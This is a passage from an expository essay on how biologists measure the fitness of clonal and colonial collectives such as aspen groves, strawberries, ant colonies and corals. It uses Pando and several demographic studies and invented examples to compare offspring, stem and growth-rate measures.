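# Measuring the Fitness of Collectives That Persist and Grow but Rarely Reproduce

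## Why counting offspring fails for some collectives

Biologists usually measure fitness, the quantity that natural selection favours, by counting offspring. An organism that leaves many surviving young has high fitness, and one that dies without offspring has a fitness of zero. This method works well for water fleas and field mustard, which complete a generation in two or three months. It works badly for some collectives (entities made of parts that can themselves live, act or multiply), such as a clonal grove of trees, a coral colony or an ecosystem. A grove can last for thousands of years and spread over a hillside while founding few or no new groves. Its fitness measured by offspring is then close to zero, even though few of its neighbours have lasted as long or cover as much ground.

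### Lewontin's conditions and the usual measure

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection. Its members vary in form, physiology or behaviour. Variants differ in fitness, meaning their rates of survival and reproduction. Fitness is heritable, so parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought this was perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

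The conditions for natural selection are very general. Inheritance may run through genes, cytoplasm or culture. Resources need not be scarce, since two bacterial strains in surplus broth undergo selection if one divides faster. The members of the population need not be organisms either. Lewontin extended the scheme from prebiotic molecules up to species and ecosystems, but warned that almost nobody had directly verified selection on units other than the organism.

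The second condition mentions survival as well as reproduction, but the third presupposes parents and offspring, and when Lewontin generalised the scheme he wrote of entities with "variation, reproduction, and heritability". In discussing the origin of life, he argued that early molecules that did not serve as templates for their own copies had no heredity and so could not undergo selection, however durable some of them were. He thought selection could act on coacervates, droplets which, in the theory of the biochemist Oparin, took in small molecules, grew, and sometimes broke down. The more stable and faster-growing compositions would have lasted, divided and replaced the rest. Stability and growth matter in this account, but the droplets also reproduce by dividing.

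The usual measure makes the dependence on offspring exact. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, describe absolute fitness, *W*, as the number of surviving offspring that an individual can expect to produce over one complete life cycle. Survival and fecundity (the output of young) are its components. In the simplest model an individual gives birth at a rate *b* and dies at a rate *d*, so that its expected lifespan is 1/*d* and

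*W* = *b*/*d*.

With a birth rate *b* of 0.2 and a death rate *d* of 0.1 per year, an individual lives ten years and leaves two offspring on average, so *W* is 2. Another common measure, the Malthusian parameter *r*, is the growth rate of a whole lineage. Here it is *b* − *d*, or 0.1 per year. Doubling both rates leaves *W* at 2 but raises *r* to 0.2, so even ordinary organisms can have the same *W* and different *r*. Smith and colleagues point out that after a disturbance has killed much of a population, selection favours the faster-living type even though its *W* is no higher.

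A longer life raises *W* only by giving an entity more time to reproduce. If *b* is zero, *W* is zero however long the entity lasts. The Malthusian parameter still reflects lifespan when *b* is zero. It reduces to −*d*, so a long-lived type declines more slowly than a short-lived one, but the parameter can never exceed zero.

Growth has an odder place. Smith and colleagues work through a plant whose seeds mature into reproducing adults at a rate *m*. Leaving seed deaths aside, they obtain

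*r* = ½ (√(4*bm* + *d*² + *m*² − 2*dm*) − *d* − *m*).

If maturing takes ten years on average (*m* = 0.1), *r* falls from 0.1 to about 0.04, while *W* stays at 2. Growth can therefore change *r* considerably, but only by affecting how soon births begin. An adult that keeps adding stems for a thousand years gains no fitness under either formula unless its size also changes its rate of birth or death.

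The definition of a Darwinian population in Godfrey-Smith (2009), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, makes the same dependence on reproduction part of the theory. It describes a collection of causally connected individual things that vary in character. The variation leads to differences in reproductive output, meaning "how much or how quickly individuals reproduce", and is to some extent heritable, in that parents cause their offspring to resemble them. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, quotes this definition and notes that it narrows two of Lewontin's three terms by treating fitness as reproductive output and heredity as likeness between parent and offspring. Under this definition, a set of groves that never start new groves is not a Darwinian population, however much the groves differ in size and age. Godfrey-Smith did not think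 reproduction was a simple idea, though. His chapter on it begins with the problem that nobody can discuss heritability or fitness without knowing which organism is the parent of which, and that in many cases this is unclear.

### Stems, clones and groups

The quaking aspen, *Populus tremuloides*, is one of the unclear cases. It reproduces by seed, but each tree also sends out underground runners that come up as what look like new trees. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard, who argues that persistence can itself be a form of fitness, describes the trunks as sharing a root system that passes nutrients to the outlying stems (quoted in Papale). The largest grove covers perhaps more than 100 acres.

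Three terms distinguish the levels. A *module* is a repeated part of a clonal or colonial organism, such as a stem or a coral polyp. A *ramet* is a physically distinct shoot or unit of a clonal plant that could in principle live alone. A *genet* is everything that grew from one fertilised egg, however many ramets it has. An aspen trunk with its own share of root is a ramet, and the whole grove is a genet if it came from one seed.

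Biologists have drawn the boundaries of an individual in different places. Prieto's *Individuality and Selection Redux* traces to Thomas Huxley, in 1852, the idea that a new individual begins with a fertilised egg. In 1977 Daniel Janzen applied this idea to aphids, which can breed for many generations without sex, and concluded that all the aphids produced between two rounds of sex are one scattered individual. John Harper and Richard Dawkins preferred to start a new unit wherever the life cycle passes through a bottleneck of one or a few cells, with or without sex. They would therefore count an aphid that develops from an unfertilised egg as a new unit, while Janzen would count it as part of an existing one. Depending on the criterion, one summer's aphids can be a single individual or many thousands.

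Even with a settled definition, offspring are hard to count. Wadgymar, Sheth and colleagues, in *Defining Fitness in Evolutionary Ecology*, give aspen, strawberries and ferns as plants whose clones often break apart, leaving no visible connection to show which pieces belong together. Seeds travel (a lowland stream can carry them 14 kilometres in winter), and identifying the plant that supplied the pollen takes genetic data. The desert plant *Welwitschia mirabilis* begins to bear cones at 20 to 40 years of age and can live for more than 600, so no research project will follow one through its reproductive life. Biologists therefore use proxies such as survival, growth or a few seasons of seed, and the choice of proxy can change the result. In a hypothetical comparison by Wadgymar and colleagues, three genotypes rank differently depending on whether fitness is measured by survival, reproduction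 or the two combined.

Better genetics and more patience would solve much of this, but they would not settle what to count when a collective and its parts can both multiply. Biologists who study group selection met this problem long ago, and they distinguish two approaches. In *multilevel selection of the first kind*, a collective's fitness is the number of offspring its members leave, and the group matters as a setting that affects how well they do. In *multilevel selection of the second kind*, a collective's fitness is the number of offspring collectives it founds before dying out. The approaches suit different questions, and a full account of a case may need both. They can give different answers when groups differ in size, because a group may gain many members and never found another group.

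### Three clones over a century

Counting offspring and counting stems can rank clones in opposite orders, as an invented example shows. Three aspen clones, each a separate genet, start a century with 100 stems apiece on similar ground. Clone A grows to 400 stems and leaves no seedling clones. Clone B stays at 100 stems and leaves one seedling clone, which has 10 stems by the end of the century. Clone C leaves two seedling clones before dying in year 40, and each of them has 10 stems by the end.

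| Measure at year 100 | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring clones | 0 | 1 | 2 | C, B, A |
| Total stems, including those of offspring clones | 400 | 110 | 20 | A, B, C |
| Original clone alive | yes | yes | no | A and B tie, above C |

Fitness is an expected value, and what happens to one clone over one century could be luck. We therefore assume that each clone represents a type whose many clones fare, on average, as it did.

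The ranking by offspring clones is then a forecast of which type will multiply. It favours C, assuming that ten-stem seedlings grow up to set seed as their parents did. But it overstates C's lead over B, because both types have two living clones at the end of the century. C's are both offspring, while B's are the parent and its one seedling. If every clone repeated its founder's century, both types would double each time, while A's type would stay at one clone per founder and make up a shrinking share of the region's clones.

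Counting stems is a better way to predict what will shade the ground in the next few decades. The three types began with a third of the stems each. Now A has 400 of 530, about three quarters, and C has under 4 per cent. Stem counts predict well as long as there is room to spread and nothing kills A as a whole. But A's stems all belong to one genet on one site, so a disease could kill them all if that genotype is susceptible, whereas C's 20 stems belong to two genets that may stand far apart.

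The survival ranking predicts least. It shows which of the original clones are likely to be alive at the next survey, but it cannot separate A from B, although one has quadrupled in size and the other has not grown. The ranking also depends on whether we score the survival of genets or lineages. Genet C is dead, but its lineage survives in its two seedlings, so scoring lineages would give a three-way tie.

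The two kinds of multilevel selection give opposite rankings of A, B and C. Suppose each new stem counts as an offspring of an older stem, which is contestable, since it could equally count as a new limb. The stems present at the start have then left an average of 4 stems each in A, 1.1 in B and 0.2 in C (counting those still standing), so A ranks first under multilevel selection of the first kind. Under the second kind, the scores are 0, 1 and 2, so A ranks last.

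### The order of decisions

Anyone who scores a collective has to choose a unit first, because the other choices depend on it. A has no offspring if the unit is the genet, but if the unit is the ramet, A is a population that has gained 300 members, and its growth counts as reproduction. A biologist who credits A with its stems and C with its seedling clones has switched units and is adding different kinds of things.

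The choice of measure should depend on the question. Offspring clones, stems and survival predict different things, and a high score on one is weak evidence about the others. These measures are likely to conflict because, as Wadgymar and colleagues explain, resources are finite, and a plant cannot use the same resources for both seed and survival. C may have died early partly because it seeded heavily.

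The length of the counting period matters more for long-lived collectives than for fleas. C's count of two offspring is final, but B's count of one could still rise. If B keeps reproducing at the same rate, it will match C after 200 years and pass it after 300. A single good seed year in A's second century could give A its first offspring. A census in year 39 would have found all three clones alive. A century is a brief sample of the life of a plant that lives for millennia, and it is biased towards whatever reproduces early and dies.

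Clones may score differently on stems or survival because of soil or luck rather than their traits. If the difference does come from traits, Lewontin's third condition still requires that those traits be inherited. Vegetative growth passes traits on well because new stems are close genetic copies of old ones, while a seedling also inherits traits from the plant that supplied the pollen. However, close copying leaves little variation within the grove for selection to act on.

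Papale takes from Godfrey-Smith a distinction between *distribution explanations*, which account for how common existing variants are, and *origin explanations*, which account for how new adaptations arise. Suppose A owes its 400 stems to a heritable tendency to send out more runners. Selection would explain why that tendency, once found in a third of the stems, is now found in three quarters of them. An explanation of how an elaborate system of runners and shared roots arose would have to show that useful changes occurred one after another, each in stock that already carried the earlier ones. None of the figures in the century's census provide evidence of that.

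## Deciding whether a collective has grown or reproduced

Whether clone A's 300 extra stems were births or growth depends on what counts as one individual. Gorelick (2012) lists some disputed cases: cuttings from a wine grape, pieces of a chopped-up starfish, aphids produced asexually in summer, and the thousands of trunks in a square kilometre of aspen. Gorelick warns that if biologists cannot systematically distinguish individuals and generations, critics can question the science that depends on them.

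### Counting seeds or counting shoots

On the *genet view*, each genet is one individual. Harper therefore classed a shoot as growth if it develops from an existing, many-celled growing point. His *Population Biology of Plants* (1977) made the distinction between genet and ramet standard.

Janzen went further in the same year in a short paper, *What Are Dandelions and Aphids?* Many dandelions set seed without sex, so each seedling is a genetic copy of the plant that bore it. Harper would count the seedling as a new individual because it begins as a single cell. Janzen counted it as part of the old one, and treated aphids the same way. He compared a dandelion clone to a very large tree that grows no trunk or permanent branches and has its crown scattered over the countryside. He called the whole clone an "evolutionary individual". Godfrey-Smith distinguishes this large genetic individual from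 the physiologically independent plants that make it up, and sees the same two levels in aspens and violets.

The main argument for the genet view is that if all the stems in a grove are genetically identical, selection among them changes nothing that later stems could inherit. New combinations of genes appear only when a seed forms through sexual reproduction. But the stems may not be completely identical. Loxdale (2003), in *Rapid changes in clonal lines*, argues that what counts as a single clonal genotype depends partly on how many genetic markers a laboratory examines, and that every member of a clone might turn out to differ if enough of the genome were examined.

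On the *ramet view*, each ramet is an individual, and suckers and seeds both count as offspring. Ramets appear and die at different times, and they compete with each other. *Evolution by individuals, plant herbivore interactions and mosaics* treats this competition as a basic difference between plants and animals, because an animal's organs depend on each other and cannot compete. A mutation in one shoot can pass to the shoots and seeds that descend from it. A long-lived clone might therefore evolve as better shoots replace worse ones, even if no new genet forms.

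Much of the disagreement depends on how much the shoots of one clone differ in heritable traits, which biologists can measure.

### Pando

The best-known test case is Pando, a quaking aspen clone in Utah's Fishlake National Forest. Pineau, Mock and colleagues (2024), in *Mosaic of Somatic Mutations in Earth's Oldest Living Organism, Pando*, report that it covers 42.6 hectares and has about 47,000 stems. Botanists first traced its outline from the trees' appearance. DeWoody, Rowe and colleagues (2008), in *"Pando" Lives*, then used DNA to confirm that a single genet filled that outline, and estimated its area at 43.6 hectares.

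A shared genotype shows that the stems descend from one seed, but not that living roots still join them. According to PRI's *Pando, one of Earth's largest living organisms* (2015), scientists have dug up patches of aspen and found the trees connected, and connected stems can share the products of photosynthesis and possibly disease. Digging up a few patches cannot establish that all 47,000 of Pando's stems belong to one unbroken root system.

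*Clonal dynamics in western North American aspen* (Mock et al., 2008) tested foresters' earlier belief that aspen seedlings were exceedingly rare in the dry interior West and that a small number of ancient clones made up most of its aspen. The team sampled two areas of Utah on a 50-metre grid. In the area that contains Pando, they took tissue from 561 stems, compared seven variable stretches of DNA and found 83 distinct genotypes. Some pairs of genotypes differed in very few places, as mutation would produce, and others in many, as sexual reproduction would. The team used this gap, the positions of the stems and a little judgement in doubtful cases to sort the genotypes into 60 genets, each grown from a single seed. The samples therefore contain 561, 83 or 60 individuals, depending on whether we count stems, genotypes or genets.

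Fifty-two of those genets share a stand with Pando. Most are small and lie near its edges, which Utah State University's *Genetic Issues and Pando* interprets as a possible sign that they grew from seed fairly recently. Seedlings are evidently less rare than foresters believed. They may not be Pando's offspring, though, because wind carries aspen seed and pollen. Pando also has three copies of its genome instead of two, and Pineau and colleagues note that plants with an odd number of copies usually have very low fertility.

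Pando's age is much less certain than its area. Size is a poor guide, since de Witte and Stöcklin (2010) found in *Longevity of clonal plants* that the size and age of clonal plants do not always correlate well. Pineau and colleagues estimated Pando's age from *somatic mutations*, which arise in the plant's body after the seed has formed. They sequenced parts of the genome in over 500 samples from Pando and its neighbours. They discarded variants that also occurred in other aspens or in more than 80 per cent of the samples, because Pando had probably inherited these from its seed. They also discarded variants found in only one sample, which could be sequencing errors. They then reconstructed a family tree of the samples from the remaining variants and converted its depth into years with a published mutation rate.

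The difficulty was in telling real mutations from errors. The team sequenced 12 samples eight times each and found 101 mutations, but only 6 of these had turned up when they sequenced the same samples once. They therefore calculated the age under three assumptions:

- If every mutation in the main data was real and none was missing, Pando was about 34,000 years old.
- If they had found only 6 per cent of the true mutations, it was about 81,000.
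- If only 6 per cent of the mutations they found were real, it was about 16,400.

The published range of roughly 16,000 to 80,000 years is the spread between these assumptions.

In a later version, *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*, the team reduced the range to about 12,000 to 37,000 years after recovering about 20 per cent of mutations in a revised comparison. Referees still doubted that the sequencing was deep enough. One objected that the mutation rate came from another tree species. The estimated age is inversely proportional to this rate, so a rate twice as high would halve every estimate. In the eLife assessment, the editors judged the evidence on clone age incomplete. Pando may well be many thousands of years old, but none of these figures is secure.

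Counts of Pando's births over a century differ even more than estimates of its age. An aspen stem lives about 110 years on average, so if Pando keeps a steady 47,000 stems, about 430 new ones must appear each year to replace those that die, or 43,000 in a century. On the ramet view, Pando is a population with 43,000 births and as many deaths, and the average stem has a fitness *W* of 1 because it just replaces itself. On the genet view, there has been no birth, death or growth, since the clone ends the century no larger than it began. It has only renewed most of its body, as it must have done many times before. Utah State University thinks it unlikely that any tissue survives from the original seedling.

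Mock and colleagues assigned 256 of their samples to Pando and found only six variants of its main genotype, each a single mutational step away. Pineau and colleagues examined far more of the genome and reported 3,942 possible mutations in 89 samples, which broadly fits Loxdale's argument. But if stems passed these mutations on, near neighbours should share many more of them than distant stems do, because a root extends only about 15 metres. The correlation between shared mutations and distance was just −0.02 across the whole clone, though it was stronger (−0.44) among leaves sampled close together.

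Pineau and colleagues suggest that the cells that give rise to Pando's new stems may be protected from mutation. A referee suspected that many of the supposed mutations were errors. Either way, there is little sign so far of heritable differences between the stems, which favours treating the grove as one individual when studying its evolution.

### Reproduction as a matter of degree

Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* offers a way to describe cases that fall between growth and reproduction. It has three criteria for how clearly a collective reproduces:

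- *Bottleneck*: a narrowing between generations, often to a single cell. Development has to start again from there, and a mutation in that cell reaches every part of the new body, so offspring can differ from one another as wholes.
- *Division of reproductive labour*: some parts specialise in producing the next generation, while others rarely or never do.
- *Integration*: the parts depend on one another, share out other tasks and maintain a boundary with the outside.

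Each is a matter of degree. Human reproduction scores high on all three, and a herd that drifts apart into two scores low.

Aspen seeds pass through a full bottleneck, whereas a sucker starts from a many-celled growing point on a root and may stay attached for life. There is also little division of labour, because a stem that grew from a sucker can extend its own roots and produce more suckers. On this scheme, suckering is at most a marginal form of reproduction. As Papale explains, Godfrey-Smith uses such gradients to predict what selection can do. High scores allow origin explanations, while middling ones allow only distribution explanations. Godfrey-Smith also accepts that a well-integrated organism can have no direct place in evolutionary explanation if it cannot reproduce. Pando might come close to this.

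Some definitions of reproduction give the bottleneck less weight. Papale reports that the philosopher James Griesemer requires *material overlap*, meaning that offspring form partly from the parent's own material, and then development, through which they become able to reproduce. A sucker meets both requirements, but an ordinary branch arguably does too, since it forms from the tree's own tissue and comes to bear seeds and further branches. Griesemer's requirements therefore do little to distinguish a new tree from a new branch unless we already know which parts to count as individuals.

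In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) objects to broadening "reproduction" to cover growth. "Reproduction is reproduction, growth is growth", he writes, and one need not include the other. He treats Pando as a single entity whose ramets are features that change as new stems come up and old ones die. He wants to explain how such an entity could adapt without reproducing, so he does not need to count a new sucker as reproduction.

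Arthur's separation of growth from reproduction makes accounts clearer, but it does not settle which of the two has occurred. He remarks that virtually the same argument would apply to any asexual species, whose members are all clones of a common ancestor. By that reasoning, a summer's aphids could be one growing entity, as Janzen thought, although each aphid develops from a single cell and later has young of its own. Someone still has to decide what counts as the entity before calling a change growth or reproduction.

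Both approaches are useful for scoring. Godfrey-Smith's criteria help to describe an awkward case, but they do not determine what fraction of a birth a sucker should count as, and any figure would be arbitrary. It is better to record the details relevant to his criteria and then follow Arthur in entering each event once, as growth or as reproduction.

### When the connection breaks

A strawberry plant sends out a runner, a plantlet takes root at its tip, and later the runner rots. If physical connection defined the individual, the plantlet would be born when the runner rots, even though it was already alive and may have been feeding itself for weeks. The loss of the runner does make the two plants' survival less closely linked. One can no longer send water to the other, so a drought can kill one and spare the other.

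The plantlet has not passed through a single-cell stage, and there is little evidence that it inherits new variation. Pineau and colleagues cite work on strawberries in which daughters grown on runners lacked mutations present in their mother plants. It makes most sense to say that the genet grew when the plantlet formed and broke in two when the runner rotted. Aspen genets also break up. Mock and colleagues found gaps in 25 of 189 genets in their other study area, and in four cases a single stem stood more than 500 metres from the rest.

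A storm that snaps a branching coral adds no polyps and usually kills some. If a broken piece lodges on the reef and survives, one colony has become two, but together they are no bigger than before. The break has therefore produced neither growth nor a new life cycle. Godfrey-Smith notes that some organisms that multiply this way have features suggesting that evolution has favoured the breaking, while in others it is an accident. This difference would matter in explaining why a coral's branches are brittle, but it does not change the number of polyps or colonies after a particular storm.

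The two coral colonies also share some risks but not others. A boat's anchor may crush one and miss the other, but a marine heatwave could kill both, because they live on the same reef and have the same genotype. Researchers therefore need to say which threats a survival score covers before treating the colonies as separate.

The genet view doesn't work for ant colonies. Every worker grew from her own egg, so a colony contains thousands of genets, and counting them would count individual ants instead of colonies. The relevant life cycle is the colony's, which runs from founding through growth to the founding of further colonies. In many species a young queen mates, flies off and starts a nest alone, which is about as narrow a bottleneck as a colony can have. In others the colony *buds*, meaning that one or more queens walk to a nearby site with a group of workers.

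Budding has a much wider bottleneck, but division of reproductive labour and integration are strong. It counts as reproduction once the new nest has its own functioning queen and no longer exchanges workers or food with the old one. Until then, the colony has only spread into another nest. Some ants, such as the Argentine ant, keep exchanging workers across a network of nests, so counting their nests would greatly overstate the number of colonies.

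### A rule for scoring

Two of the four facts in these cases, a new life cycle and independent variation, determine whether to record a reproduction. The new entity must have started again from a founding stage, and it must be able to differ from its source as a whole and pass the difference on. The other two, physical connection and shared fate, determine how many separate units to follow when measuring survival.

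| Event | Connected? | Shared fate? | New life cycle? | Independent variation? | Record as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen sucker | Usually | Largely | No | Little known | Growth |
| Strawberry plantlet after the runner rots | No | Partly | No | Little known | One genet in two pieces |
| Coral fragment | No | Partly | No | Little known | One genet in two pieces |
| Ant bud that still exchanges workers | Yes | Largely | Not yet | Not yet | Growth |
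| Independent ant bud with a queen | No | Mostly not | Yes | Yes | Reproduction |
| Aspen seedling | No | Mostly not | Yes | Yes | Reproduction |

The two facts we use to identify reproduction can conflict. A dandelion grown from an asexual seed has begun a new life cycle, but it is a genetic copy of its parent apart from any mutations. In such cases we should report both the number of plants and the number of clones, and calculate fitness separately for each count. If the ranking of two clones depends on which count we use, the report should give both rankings.

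When connection and shared fate conflict, as they do for two coral colonies in a heatwave, the report should give the number of separate pieces and name the threats that could destroy them together. It should also distinguish observations from guesses. For Pando over a century, it would list one genet that stayed alive throughout, about 43,000 new stems, and about as many stem deaths if its size held steady. It would add that root connections have been confirmed only in patches of aspen and that the number of seedling offspring is unknown.

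## Measuring fitness by growth

Under the scoring rule above, an aspen sucker counts as growth, so a clone that spreads only by suckers has no offspring. Biologists who study clonal plants still use growth to measure fitness. Some treat growth as a predictor of how much seed a genet will produce. Others think new shoots contribute to fitness directly, whether or not the genet produces seed.

### A forecast of seed, or fitness itself

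Harper's method of plant demography belongs with the forecasters. Clarke (2012), in *Plant individuality*, describes how it works. A field worker marks off an area, returns at regular intervals and records how many parts each genet has gained and lost:

modules next year = modules this year + births − deaths.

Researchers can measure growth by the number of any easily counted part, from leaves to whole trees. A genet's seed output is its number of ramets times the average output per ramet, so doubling the ramets should double the seed output if the new ramets produce as much seed as the old ones.

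The forecast fails for plants that set no seed. All the *Hydrilla verticillata* in Florida is female. It spreads by tubers and by buds that drop off the plant, and it has choked waterways throughout the state. On a strict genet view, its fitness is zero. Defenders of that view reply that the plant is only doing well in the short term, because without sex it cannot recombine its genes when conditions change. Clarke notes that both sides can cite comparisons of extinction rates in sexual and asexual lineages.

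In 1992, the ecologist Torbjörn Fagerström proposed a measure in the journal *Oikos* that handles both kinds of plant. It is based on the *meristem*, or growing point, a patch of tissue that keeps dividing and can produce every part of a plant. A generation runs from one growing point to the next, instead of from seed to seed. A growing point can die, stay dormant and available for later, propagate vegetatively by making a shoot that carries new growing points, or propagate sexually by making a flower whose seeds grow into seedlings with growing points of their own.

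To calculate fitness, we follow a set of growing points for a year and count the living growing points that they leave. Suppose we start with 100:

- 50 grow into shoots, which carry 70 living growing points at the end of the year.
- 20 turn into flowers and leave 10 established seedlings, each with one growing point.
- 20 stay dormant, and 18 of them survive.
- 10 die.

The total is 98, so the average growing point has a fitness of 0.98 for the year. Clarke adds that biologists usually weight each type of offspring by relatedness. A seedling from a cross carries half of its mother's genes, so the 10 seedlings would count as 5 and the fitness would fall to 0.93. Fagerström counts any new part that can give rise to a whole plant, regardless of its size or origin.

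Pan and Price (2001) argued that clonal growth should count toward fitness whichever unit a biologist uses. If the unit is the genet, extra ramets help it live longer and produce more seed. If the unit is the ramet, a new ramet is an offspring, just as a seedling is. They also described "genotypic selection", in which the traits of genotypes that produce ramets faster immediately become more common among the ramets. The next generation of genets changes only to the extent that those traits pass through seed.

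Aarssen (2014) argues in *Estimating fitness from offspring counts in clonal seed plants* that if fitness is the success of an allele (a variant of a gene) in surviving and being copied, it should be measured by how many plants carry the allele. Aarssen counts *rooted units*, each a root and a shoot that meet at a distinct local junction in the plant's vascular system. This gives a practical way to tell a sucker with its own roots from a branch, which Griesemer's criteria did not.

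Aarssen answers three objections to counting clonal offspring. They are usually genetically identical, but so are the seedlings of plants that produce seeds asexually, and biologists count those. Young suckers draw food from the parent, but so does an embryo inside a seed. Mature stems may keep helping each other through their roots, but neighbouring plants of non-clonal species also help each other.

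These replies work if we want to know which alleles will be common among the stems. They are less useful for explaining adaptation, because identical suckers still provide no variation for selection to act on.

### The yearly multiplication rate

The simplest growth score is λ (lambda), the factor by which the number of modules multiplies in a year. If *s* is the fraction of modules that survive the year, and *c* is the number of new modules per existing module that are alive at the end of it, then

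λ = *s* + *c*.

λ is Harper's sum divided by the number of modules at the start. A clone grows if λ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If Pando's size holds steady, it replaces about 0.9 per cent of its stems a year, so λ = 0.991 + 0.009 = 1. λ is the same whether we call a sucker a birth or a new limb, so it is useful where biologists disagree about which it is.

Two more invented clones, D and E, show how λ behaves. Each begins with 100 stems. D spreads only by suckers, while E makes fewer suckers but also some seedlings.

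| | Clone D | Clone E |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of stems surviving a year | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| New suckers per stem | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Established seedlings per stem | 0 | 0.03 |
| λ, all stems | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| All stems after 100 years | about 13,150 | about 725 |
| Stems in the original clone after 100 years | about 13,150 | about 37 |

Over a century, D multiplies about 131-fold (1.05 to the power of 100) and E only about 7-fold. Without the seedlings, the original E clone has a λ of 0.95 + 0.04 = 0.99, so it shrinks to 37 per cent of its starting size. By the end, about 95 per cent of E's stems belong to other genets. But the original E clone founds about 190 seedling clones over the century and D founds none, so counting offspring clones would rank E far above D.

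E's score depends on the generous assumption that seedlings survive, sucker and set seed at the same rates as adult stems from their first year. If they instead survive as well as adults but produce no suckers or seed for ten years, E's λ falls to about 1.007, which would only double its stems in a century. D has no seedlings, so its score does not change.

The score also depends on what we count. The figure of 1.02 is for stems. If we count copies of E's genes instead, each seedling counts as half, so λ is 1.005 and the increase over a century is about 1.6-fold. In species whose plants are both male and female, a plant makes up the other half, on average, through the seeds it fathers, but an aspen clone does not because it has only one sex.

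Small errors in λ matter because they compound. A difference of 0.03 a year between D and E becomes an 18-fold difference in a century. But we could easily miss the yearly difference if we surveyed only 100 stems in each clone. If stems live and die independently, and new stems arise at random, the standard error of D's λ would be nearly 0.04. To reduce the standard error of the difference between the clones to 0.01, we would need about 2,650 stems from each, and the survey would still cover only one year's weather.

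### Stems of different sizes

The formula λ = *s* + *c* treats all modules alike, but a newly sprouted stem may be years away from producing another. Demographers therefore sort stems into classes and estimate the yearly rates for each class.

Suppose that in a year 70 per cent of small stems stay small, 10 per cent become large and the rest die. Of the large stems, 95 per cent survive, and each produces 0.2 new small ones. A clone of 100 small stems then falls to 80 after a year, while a clone of 100 large stems rises to 115. The two clones differ only in the starting size of their stems. If the rates stay the same, both settle into a mixture of about 39 per cent small stems and 61 per cent large, and then grow by 1.4 per cent a year, a factor of 1.014. Demographers report this long-run factor as λ, which is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of yearly rates. An estimate from a single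 year's growth could fall anywhere from 0.80 to 1.15, depending on the initial mix of small and large stems.

In *Mobile dune fixation by a fast-growing clonal plant*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) used a version of this method in which size varies continuously. They studied *Hedysarum laeve*, a shrub that spreads through sand by underground stems and that China sows from the air to stop dunes moving. They followed 19,057 ramets in three plots in Inner Mongolia, totalling 1,376 square metres, through yearly censuses from 2007 to 2009.

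The team calculated that the number of ramets grew with a λ of 1.27 in the first year and 1.53 in the second, and a long-run rate of 1.32 after allowing for fluctuation between years. All of the increase came from clonal growth. About 2 per cent of ramets flowered, but the team found no seedlings in the plots and only two outside them. If we counted only offspring that start from seed, these populations would have had a fitness of zero even though they grew by a quarter to a half each year.

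Survival depended heavily on size. A ramet of average height, 50 centimetres, had less than a 10 per cent chance of lasting the year, while in the second year ramets between one and two metres tall had a chance of 45 to 98 per cent. The average ramet produced 1.4 new ones in the first year and only 1.0 in the second, which was also drier, yet λ was higher in the second, so counting new ramets alone would have ranked the years wrongly. λ was higher because the new ramets were taller that year and survival was better. Survival accounted for 67 per cent of the difference in λ between the years, and clonal propagation for only 6 per cent.

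Within each year, a 1 per cent change in clonal propagation still altered λ more than a 1 per cent change in any other rate, including survival. In clone D, survival has the larger effect, because stems live for 20 years on average and survival contributes 0.95 to its λ of 1.05. A manager would therefore do more for the dune shrub by helping it to sprout, and more for D by protecting its existing stems.

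These rates describe the plots, not individual genets. Li and colleagues could not tell the genets apart because the underground stems run for metres and each genet has many ramets. One clone might have been taking over while another disappeared. Their λ is good evidence that the shrub can cover a dune, but it does not show that one genotype is fitter than another.

The results differed for a woodland herb with a slower life cycle. Lin, Miriti and Goodell (2016), in *Demographic consequences of greater clonal than sexual reproduction in Dicentra canadensis*, followed 5,745 plants at three Ohio sites for three years. The herb makes seeds and small spare tubers, which can sprout or lie dormant, so it has all three of Fagerström's options. The researchers buried seeds and tubers in baskets to see how many came up, then calculated how much each route through the life cycle contributed to λ.

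Tubers contributed significantly more than seeds at two sites in isolated patches of forest, and about as much as seeds at the third, in a well-forested landscape. Growth rates were generally stable even though seed production varied widely. Substituting the vital rates of hand-pollinated plants, or of plants kept from pollinators, made no difference to λ. In the short term, growth in these populations therefore depends little on how much seed the flowers set.

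Researchers handle clonal growth inconsistently, which makes published values of λ hard to compare. *Accounting for clonality in comparative plant demography* (2017) covers 55 combinations of species and study from the Central European flora. About 30 per cent ignored clonality, another 30 per cent treated it as growth of the parent ramet, and 40 per cent treated it as a separate form of reproduction. The choice seriously biases other figures, such as generation time. In *Are you my mother?*, a conference paper on clonal plants whose stems do not persist above ground, the predicted growth rate changed with the method used to assign new stems to parents. Some methods assigned more of the new stems to large parents, which made λ depend more on what happened to large stems.

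### Colonies of polyps

In corals and bryozoans (small colonial animals that often form crusts on rocks and seaweed), by contrast, the modules are joined in one body, so the size that affects survival is usually that of the colony. Large colonies tend to survive injuries that would kill small ones. A fish bite or a patch of disease that would kill a colony of ten polyps may destroy only a small part of a colony of a thousand. A colony can also shrink and regrow, so a small colony may be young or the remnant of an old one.

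Egg production can rise faster than the number of polyps because in many corals the youngest polyps, at the growing edge, do not yet breed. For example, in a flat, round colony with a non-breeding margin one centimetre wide, only a quarter of the area can breed at a radius of 2 centimetres, but 81 per cent can at 10 centimetres. Between those sizes the colony's area grows 25-fold and its breeding area 81-fold, so a polyp count would understate the gain in fecundity by a factor of more than three.

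This also means that breaking up a colony can lower its fitness even if no polyps die. Twenty-five of the small colonies have as many polyps as the large one but less than a third of its breeding area, and each is easier to kill. But if they are scattered, they would probably not all die at once. For colonial animals, we should therefore record colony sizes as well as the total number of polyps, and estimate survival and egg production separately for each size class.

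Gardner and Mangel (1999), in *Modeling investments in seeds, clonal offspring, and translocation in a clonal plant*, put the same problem into a formula. Their model plant has a parent ramet of biomass *B*₁ and an offspring ramet of biomass *B*₂, and its fitness at the end of a season is

*B*₁ᶻ + *B*₂ᶻ.

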